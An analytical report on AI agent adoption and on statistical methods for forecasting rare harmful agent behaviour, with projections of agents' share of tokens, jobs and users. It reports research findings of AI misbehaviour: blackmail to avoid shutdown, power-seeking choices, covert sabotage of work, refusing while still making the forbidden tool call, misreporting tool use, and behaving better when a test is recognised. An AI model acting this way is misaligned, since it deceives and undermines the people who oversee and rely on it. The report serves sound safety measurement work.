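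Tools seem to change how models behave. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), prompts that models refused when they could only write text led to many more violations once they had working tools. Some models wrote a refusal and made the forbidden tool call anyway. This is evidence that good behaviour in chat doesn't guarantee good behaviour with tools, but not that models have harmful goals.

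*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents can also cause harm on their own, while harm from a chat depends on the user choosing to act on the answer.

### Expected counts

If an event has probability p on each try and there are N tries, the expected number of events is N·p. The chance that a single try passes without the event is 1 − p, so if the tries are independent, the chance of at least one event is

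1 − (1 − p)^N

For an event with a one-in-a-million chance per try, the two formulas give:

| Tries | Expected number of events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query would produce about one a day if it answered a million queries a day. This is an average; about 37% of days would have none, and others would have two or more.

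If the tries aren't independent, the expected number of failures stays the same, but the chance of at least one changes. For example, if failures come in batches of 100 because they share a cause, the average can still be one per million tries, but any given million tries has only about a 1% chance of containing a failure. Agent failures can share causes. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the four incidents Anthropic found in its transcript review all occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner.

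### What the Claude figures imply

Applied to Anthropic's figures, the expected counts are:

| Event | Expected number per million |
|---|---|
| API tool call that appears irreversible | about 8,000 |
| API tool call with no apparent human involvement | at least 270,000 |
| Claude Code turn above the 99.9th percentile | 1,000 |

The last number is true by definition. What can change is how long those turns last and how many turns people start.

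The most useful number for assessing risk would be how many irreversible actions agents take with nobody involved, but Anthropic has not published it. Multiplying the share of calls that are irreversible (0.8%) by the share with nobody involved (27%) gives about 2,200 per million calls. This estimate is valid only if the two conditions are unrelated, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 8,000. Companies may require approval for the actions they can't undo, which would make it lower. But one group of calls in the sample automatically sent meeting reminders, which can't be taken back, and scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy. Calls like these would make it higher.

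The figure for long turns can't be combined with the other two, because it comes from Claude Code and Anthropic can't tell which API calls belong to the same run.

Some of the calls, especially the riskiest, probably came from security tests rather than real work. The group of calls with the highest average risk, 6.0 out of 10, involved building hidden backdoors to steal API keys, and scored 8.0 for autonomy. Excluding the tests might remove much of the overlap between high risk and high autonomy. But the study's minimum group size would hide a dangerous use by a single company.

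Most irreversible actions are harmless, such as an ordinary email to a customer. If one in a million did serious harm, agents would cause one such event per 125 million tool calls. If one in a thousand did, they would cause eight per million calls. Usage data can't distinguish these cases because they measure how often agents take irreversible actions, but not how often those actions cause harm.

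### Forecasting from small tests

The rate of harm is hard to measure because it can vary widely between situations. Suppose a model handles a million queries, and ten of them each have a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply while the rest have none. The average chance of harm per query is one in a million, and the chance of at least one harmful reply is 65%. Yet a test of 1,000 randomly chosen queries has only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

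Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such risks from small tests. It relies on the fact that a query can have a small chance of producing a harmful reply even if the model refuses it nearly every time. The method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's reply shows the harmful behaviour, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful text.
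2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the differences between probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. To forecast for n queries, find the score at which S equals 1/n and convert it back to a probability. This estimates the chance of harm from the worst of the n queries.

In the invented example below, the exponent in the probability halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold (10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and so on). In practice, the fitted line determines how fast the exponent shrinks.

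| Queries | Chance of a harmful reply to the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | test |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3 | forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen no harm, yet among 100,000 queries, one would produce harm about a third of the time. The forecast can also be used in a version of the earlier formula that gives each query its own probability, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues found that the resulting probability of at least one harmful reply could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

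Researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings the figure was 72%, and some misses were very large.

In another experiment, which is closer to agents, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each set, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions, one of which might increase its power or avoid a shutdown. They forecast how many sets would make the model prefer the misaligned action, using only tests in which none had. The forecasts were off by about elevenfold on average, compared with more than 10,000-fold for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all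 the scores.

That is a good result for events that hadn't yet occurred, but picking an answer to a multiple-choice question differs from taking an action with tools. The deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will receive after release, and the shift to agents breaks that assumption. A sample of last year's chats would contain few long runs with access to live systems, so its ten highest scores might be useless for estimating the risk in such runs.

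### Cheaper estimates and replayed conversations

Later work has made it possible to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to one query from fewer samples. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample replies from it, and weight each harmful reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in five. In 500 samples, the original would probably never give that reply, while the unsafe version would give it about 100 times. Each of those replies would get a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate would be 100 × 1/2,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000.

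In their tests this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They also showed that testing a single reply per query can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took one answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they took 10,000 answers to each. Small changes in wording also mattered, and one paraphrase raised another model's estimated chance of harm from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. This sensitivity to wording is a serious problem for forecasts about agents, since every long run builds up a different history.

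Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, and their method requires access to the model's weights. Two 2026 papers by other researchers address the statistics of rare outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* adapts techniques from statistical physics, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a way to score estimates of probabilities as low as one in a billion.

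OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes another method, which uses real past conversations instead of queries written for a test. The new model writes a replacement for the old model's last reply in each conversation, and automated graders count how many of the new replies show misbehaviour. The forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but they were more accurate for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

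GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and an actual rate of 35.2, the largest forecasting error for that model. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay system and the real product.

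Replaying agent runs is harder because the agent's actions change files and other systems, and giving an unreleased model live access could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI staff. When the simulating model had aids such as a copy of the code and a database of earlier tool responses, a model used to tell simulated runs from real ones did no better than chance.

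OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, a behaviour at that rate would occur 90,000 times a week. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million conversations.

### More occasions, but also more evidence

If agents take ten times as many actions, developers would have to cut the failure rate per action to a tenth to keep the number of failures the same. The actions may also become riskier, as Anthropic expects agents with high autonomy in high-risk work to become more common as they spread beyond software. People can test code by running it, but checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it.

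Growth also makes it easier to study these situations. If a situation arises in one conversation in a million, a replay of 100,000 conversations will probably not include it. If it becomes a thousand times as common, the replay will contain about 100 examples. Developers can then see what their models do and train them on similar cases.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that nearly all alignment training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. In fictional tests in which the model acted as an agent, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic later broadened the training, and every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has passed this test without any blackmail.

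Some evidence also suggests that such gains last. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* found that 84% of the improvement from safety training survived later helpfulness training, although the researchers had expected most of it to disappear.

But fixing one situation doesn't necessarily fix others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training that explained the reasons for good behaviour worked better. Anthropic got a large improvement from training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, even though Claude took no action in them.

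The case for optimism is strongest for failures that happen often enough to find and are mild enough to learn from. It is much weaker for irreversible disasters, because there may be no earlier example to learn from. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic autonomous action.

### Whether the situations produce harmful goals

A count of long or unsupervised runs doesn't show why an agent acted as it did. An agent would make the same tool call whether it deleted a file because it misread an instruction or to hide a mistake. A record of a million harmless actions is good evidence about those kinds of action, but not about conditions the agents never encountered.

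In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models in simulated jobs and found that some secretly sabotaged work they objected to. They caution that their rates are rough and don't carry over to real use, because they searched for such failures. Most models showed no covert sabotage in 20 runs each, but a model that did it in 10% of runs would still have a 12% chance of showing none in 20.

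The statistical methods also treat harmful behaviour as partly random. But if a situation gives a model a reason to cause harm, every copy may respond in much the same way, because they all have the same weights. The number of failures would then be close to the number of times the situation arises, and a low average failure rate would only mean that the situation had been rare.

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all the runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replaying real agent runs is therefore probably a better way to look for harmful goals than inventing scenarios, but replays cover only situations that agents have already encountered.

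## When agents become the majority: projections by tokens, sessions and people

How soon long agent runs become common depends on whether one counts tokens, sessions or people. Agents already account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter and most of the text that OpenAI's business customers generate. But few individual users have started using agents, and nobody has published agents' share of sessions.

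| What is counted | Latest figure for agents | Date | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, OpenRouter | 76% (EconoTimes) | October 2026 | Yes |
| All tokens, Google | about 3% from one group of agent tools (Heffernan) | May 2026 | Not published |
| Uncached tokens, OpenRouter | roughly 40% to 60%, leaving out mixed keys | Late September 2026 | Unclear |
| Output tokens, OpenRouter | about 37%, leaving out mixed keys | Late September 2026 | Probably not |
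| Output tokens, OpenAI business accounts | 63.3% (Johnston and colleagues) | June 2026 | Yes |
| Output tokens, OpenAI personal accounts | 16.5% (Johnston and colleagues) | June 2026 | No |
| Requests, OpenRouter | over 25% ended in a tool call, Anthropic's models only (TeamDay) | About the start of 2026 | Not published |
| Sessions | none | – | Not published |
| People with OpenAI business accounts | 17.3% used Codex | June 2026 | No |
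| People with OpenAI personal accounts | under 1% used Codex | June 2026 | No |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion | 40% scaling agents (McKinsey) | August 2026 | No |

The Google figure covers only the company's internal use of developer tools that run on Antigravity, its agent platform. According to Heffernan, that use rose from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to over three trillion in May. Google's customers run agents too, so the true share is higher, but Google doesn't publish it.

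Agents are further behind when measured by the value of work. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) estimates that about 1% of the $20 trillion of work that AI could affect goes through agents. PitchBook also reports that bots make 57.5% of requests for web pages, but that count includes search-engine crawlers and other simple programs, so it doesn't show that agents are the majority.

### Projecting a share through its odds

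Extending a straight line through a rising share soon takes it above 100%, which is impossible. Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose by 68 points in a year, and another year at that rate would take it to 144%. The usual solution is to project the odds instead, which are s/(1 − s) for a share s. Here, the odds are the number of agent tokens per non-agent token. They can grow without limit while the share approaches 100%.

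If agents' tokens double every A months and all other tokens double every B months, the odds double every T months, where

1/T = 1/A − 1/B

Projecting the odds therefore assumes that agents' use keeps outgrowing other use by the same margin. It makes no assumption about total use.

For OpenRouter, the steps are:

1. In October 2025 the share was 8%, so the odds were 0.08/0.92 = 0.087. In October 2026 it was 76%, and the odds were 0.76/0.24 = 3.17.
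2. The odds grew by a factor of 3.17/0.087 = 36.4. Since log₂ 36.4 is 5.2, they doubled 5.2 times in 12 months, or once every 2.3 months.
3. A share of 90% corresponds to odds of 9. Getting there from 3.17 takes log₂(9/3.17) = 1.5 more doublings, or about three and a half months, which gives a date around the start of February 2027.

The last two months of data give a later date. If all keys together used about 10.3 trillion tokens a day on 10 August, agents' 7.3 trillion was 71% of the total, or odds of 2.45 to 1. By October, just over two months later, the odds had grown only 1.29-fold. At that pace they double about every six months, and agents' share reaches 90% around July 2027.

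### Why both dates are fragile

The August share is an estimate. *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*, an article by 一色, the editor of a Japanese technology site, cites OpenRouter as saying that it processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day that month. At that volume, agents' share was at most about 73%. If mixed keys used as many tokens in August as in late September, the share was about 67%. Starting from 67% moves the projected date for reaching 90% to March 2027, and starting from 73% moves it to the end of the year.

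The October figure matters even more because the share in late September was 80%. The table shows how long the odds took to double in each period. The February share depends on Tom's Hardware's calculation that mixed keys grew 4.7-fold by August.

| Period | Agents' share | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to 6 February 2026 | 8% to about 38% | 1.3 months |
| 6 February to 10 August 2026 | about 38% to 71% | 3 months |
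| 10 August to late September 2026 | 71% to 80% | 2.3 months |
| 10 August to October 2026 | 71% to 76% | 6 months |

Through September, the series shows no slowdown since the spring, and at that pace the share would have reached 90% by mid-December 2026. If the series ends in October instead, it shows a sharp slowdown, and the projected date is seven months later. The September and October figures probably cover different sets of customers, so the gap may come mostly from a difference in measurement.

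Relabelling keys could have the same effect. If keys with 5% of OpenRouter's tokens moved from the mixed band to the agentic band, the agentic share would rise from 71% to 76% without anyone using AI differently. A few heavy users affect the share less. If a customer with a tenth of all agentic tokens left, it would drop from 76% to about 74%.

Free models are a bigger source of noise. 一色 reports that in late August one anonymous free model, Ox Alpha, reached 17.5 trillion tokens a week within days of its release, when OpenRouter's total was roughly 115 trillion. A free model popular for roleplay could add 8.4 trillion tokens of chat in a week, which would have cut agents' share in the last week of September from 80% to 76%.

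These dates also can't be extended to AI use as a whole, because OpenRouter carries only a small part of it, mostly for developers. A projection for all AI use would need agents' share of use at OpenAI or Google, measured the same way at least twice, and neither company has published even one figure.

### From tokens to jobs

Converting agents' share of tokens to their share of jobs requires knowing m, the average number of tokens an agent's job uses divided by the average for a chat. The ratio of agent to chat tokens is m times the ratio of agent to chat jobs. On OpenRouter in October, the token ratio was 3.17, so agents did most of the jobs only if m was below 3.17.

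Published estimates of m are all higher than that, but they vary widely. Exame cites Anthropic's finding from June 2025 that agents use about four times as many tokens as chats, and systems of several agents about 15 times as many. The technology research firm Gartner puts the range at five to 30 times, according to Mentat. *DigDig* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, describes a study by some of the lab's researchers that found agentic coding used 1,000 times as many tokens as chat about code.

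The table gives the implied share of jobs and the month when agents would do half of them if the odds kept doubling at either pace.

| Tokens per agent job, relative to a chat | Agents' share of jobs, October 2026 | Half of jobs, odds doubling every 2.3 months | Half of jobs, odds doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | November 2026 | December 2026 |
| 15 | 17% | March 2027 | November 2027 |
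| 30 | 10% | May 2027 | May 2028 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | May 2028 | late 2030 |

A ratio of four is probably too low for 2026, since agents now run longer than when Anthropic measured it. The ratio of 1,000 comes from coding tasks that suit agents unusually well. The Stanford researchers also found that the tokens an agent will need are very hard to predict, even for the agent itself. The ratio rises as agents' jobs get longer, so it won't stay fixed.

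Agents account for a small share of ChatGPT and Codex sessions combined. Suppose each of Codex's 5 million weekly users in June started 50 sessions a week, and each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users started three conversations a week. Codex would then have about 6% of the total. Both averages are guesses, but the ratio between them would have to be about 14 times higher for Codex to reach half.

### From tokens to people

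Codex's weekly users grew fivefold in the first five months of 2026, doubling about every two months. At that pace, Codex would grow from 5 million weekly users to 600 million, half as many as ChatGPT has, around September 2027, after just under seven more doublings. This is hard to believe, because ChatGPT, the fastest-growing consumer product of its time, took more than two and a half years to reach 700 million.

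Engineers at companies are much closer to half. Johnston and colleagues report that Codex's share of the average engineer's output on business accounts quintupled between the start of 2026 and 11 June, to 26.8%. The odds implied by that share had been doubling every two months. At that pace, the average would pass half in early September. Lawyers were at 1.9%. Even at the engineers' pace, they wouldn't reach half until May 2027, and there is no evidence that they are moving that fast.

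A product change could make these projections out of date. OpenAI could give ordinary ChatGPT users an agent without asking them to install anything, much as Google put AI summaries above its search results. The number of people using an agent would then jump within weeks, whether or not they wanted one.

### Published forecasts

Most published forecasts come from people who benefit when AI use grows, and none of those below comes from a government or statistical office. Only one forecast has been out long enough to test, and it did well. Aubakirova and colleagues expected in December 2025 that agents would soon take over most AI processing, and the odds method gives an estimate of around April 2026 for when agents passed 50% of tokens on OpenRouter.

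Daniel Newman, chief executive of the technology research firm Futurum Group, wrote of the August data that AI was using AI five times as much as humans were, and that the ratio would go to ten and then higher. Tom's Hardware quotes him mentioning 20 and 30. He gave no dates, and his firm benefits from interest in AI. The ratio had risen from 5.2 to 7.3 by late September. At that pace it would reach ten in mid-November and 30 around April 2027. A ratio of ten would raise agents' share of tokens only slightly. If mixed keys kept their 9%, agents would have 83% of the total, three points more than in late September.

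OpenRouter's Peter Walker writes in OnlyCFO that it is reasonable to assume agents will use far more tokens than humans from now on. This seems safe for OpenRouter, where agents' use would have to fall by more than four-fifths to drop below human use, if human use stayed the same. Contrary Research quotes his colleague Chris Clark making a much stronger prediction, that within five to ten years most knowledge-based companies will spend more on AI processing than on salaries. OpenRouter charges customers a fee when they buy credit, so it earns more if he is right.

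A few companies already roughly match Clark's forecast. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting* reports that Ramp's customers at the 99th percentile spend almost $90,000 a year per employee on AI, compared with about $7,300 at the 90th percentile and $136 at the median. The median customer's spending would have to nearly double every year to reach $100,000 per employee in ten years.

Gartner forecast in March 2026 that running a question through a very large model will cost providers over 90% less by 2030. Mentat concludes that companies' bills will still rise, because agents use so many more tokens. That holds only if an agent's job uses more than ten times the tokens of a chat. At a tenth of today's price, a job that uses 30 times the tokens would cost three times as much as a chat does now.

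### Prices, spending and hardware

Price cuts reduce agents' costs most when they apply to cached text, because nearly all the text an agent reads is cached. At Claude Sonnet 5's prices, halving the price of cached tokens would make agents' tokens about 17% cheaper and people's less than 2% cheaper. If customers bought slightly more than 1% more tokens for each 1% price cut, the odds of a token coming from an agent would rise by about a fifth. Doubling the odds would take roughly four increases of that size, so even repeated cuts of this kind explain only a small part of the change since 2025.

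How strongly customers respond to price cuts is disputed. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when OpenAI discounted two models from 27 July to 14 August 2026, daily use of one rose 5.6-fold and of the other 13.8-fold, while use of a third that stayed at list price rose 1.1-fold. But most of the share the discounted models gained came from other developers' models, so much of the jump was switching. For the market as a whole, Demirer and his co-authors estimate that a 1% price cut raises use by only slightly more than 1% in the short run. Both results suggest that price cuts move existing work between models more than they create new work for agents.

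Forecasts conflict most directly on spending. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian wrote in October that "it feels like we're at the top of the S-curve", according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). An S-curve is the usual path of adoption, which starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again. Paid AI adoption among Ramp's customers had risen only 0.62 percentage points in September, to 55.9%. SemiAnalysis concludes from the enormous gap between the median customer and the heaviest spenders that the curve still has plenty of room to rise.

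Kharazian's adoption figure counts firms that pay for any AI, and that number is growing slowly, while SemiAnalysis describes how much each firm could spend if it came to resemble the heaviest users. They disagree about whether ordinary firms will come to resemble them, and so far the evidence favours Kharazian. Startups backed by venture capital spent a median of $76 per employee a month, and firms owned by private equity spent $7. Freedom Bunker points out that Ramp and Anthropic share many investors, so Kharazian's scepticism isn't what one would expect from self-interest.

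*Jevons or Bust*, by the investor a16z, was written during an earlier flat spell and notes that each previous plateau in token use had ended in a new high. In the autumn of 2026, however, token use kept rising while spending stayed level, and new highs in tokens don't show that customers will pay more. Spending may now be rising too, as Freedom Bunker reports that token spending on Ramp in the week to 15 November was 12% higher than a month earlier.

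A hardware shortage could hold back agents more than chat. In *There’s not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes the heads of Google, Amazon and Nvidia on the lack of capacity, which Amazon's Andy Jassy expects to last through 2027. All three companies sell computing power or chips and benefit if capacity seems scarce. But Tom's Hardware reports that the memory maker Micron also expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028, and cached context uses memory. If providers charged more to store context or deleted it sooner, agents would incur the extra cost at every step, while someone asking a single question would hardly notice. However, business use falls by more than half on Sundays, leaving idle machines that scheduled agents could use cheaply.

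### Longer runs and new kinds of work

METR's horizons have been doubling about every four months, which should push up the token share faster than the number of jobs, because an agent that takes twice as many steps reads about three times as much text. Scheduled runs and groups of agents have a similar effect. So far the economics of always-on agents look poor. SpaceX's Grok Bot, launched in August 2026, gives each agent its own cloud computer that stays on. Similarweb estimates that its daily users grew from fewer than 100,000 in early September to over 600,000 by 26 October, so demand evidently exists at the current price. But on 1 November Elon Musk wrote that the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", as Freedom Bunker reports.

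Whether most people end up using agents probably depends most on how far agents spread beyond software. Johnston and colleagues plausibly argue that software came first because it is digital, divides into small parts and produces results that can be checked. Better tools for operating ordinary office programs will help agents spread to other work. Heffernan cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that agents' success rate on OSWorld, a set of tasks on real computer systems, rose from 12% to about 66%. An office worker whose agent fails about one time in three still has to check everything it does.

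The spread of agents has stalled in shopping. OpenAI let people buy goods inside ChatGPT from September 2025 and scaled the feature back in March 2026. Several people involved told the trade publication Modern Retail that it hadn't increased sales. Visits to American shops from AI services doubled on Black Friday 2026, after growing by 805% the year before. In those visits, a person clicked a link and did the buying, so they aren't evidence of agent use.

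OpenAI's September pause hardly affected agents elsewhere, and another pause by one company would probably have as little effect, because customers can switch. The leading developer has only 21% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to OnlyCFO, and no developer can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A pause across the whole industry would matter more, mainly by delaying the better models that agents need for longer jobs, but it wouldn't remove the agents already in use.

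### Signs by the end of 2027

Agents' share of OpenRouter tokens will not help much to distinguish a fast shift from a slow one. By December 2027 it would be above 99% if the odds kept doubling every 2.3 months, and about 94% if they doubled every six. It could reach 90% even if agents never spread beyond programmers. The measures below would separate these three cases better. The thresholds are rough judgements, and the first column gives the starting point.

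| Measure and latest value | Fast shift | Slow shift | Confined to coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on OpenAI business accounts who use Codex: 17.3% | Over half | A quarter to a third | Most engineers, few others |
| People on OpenAI personal accounts who use Codex: under 1% | Over 10% | 1% to 3% | No more than about 3% |
| Codex's share of the average lawyer's output: 1.9% | Over half | About 10% | Under 5% |
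| Sunday's share of business tokens on Ramp: 6.3% | Over 10% | 6% to 8% | 6% to 8% |

The 3% ceiling for coding comes from the number of programmers. If the world has about 40 million programmers and all of them used Codex, they would make up about 3% of ChatGPT's current users. If the share of personal accounts using agents rose well above that, it would mean that people who don't write software had started using them.

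The Sunday threshold comes from a similar calculation. If unattended agents running evenly all week used a fraction u of businesses' tokens, and the rest kept its present pattern, Sunday's share would be about 6.3 + 8u per cent. It would pass 10% when these agents used nearly half of the tokens. But Sunday's share was 9.8% at the end of 2025, when such agents were surely rarer. Hobby projects or bulk jobs may have caused that, so a rise would be convincing only if Ramp could show that it came from agents.

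If OpenAI built Codex's abilities into ordinary ChatGPT, the number of Codex users would no longer be a good measure of agent use. Better measures would be the share of ChatGPT turns that use an outside tool, which was 21.9% in June 2026, and the number of tool calls per turn. The share alone could rise because of more web searches, whereas turns with dozens of calls would mean that people were handing over whole tasks.
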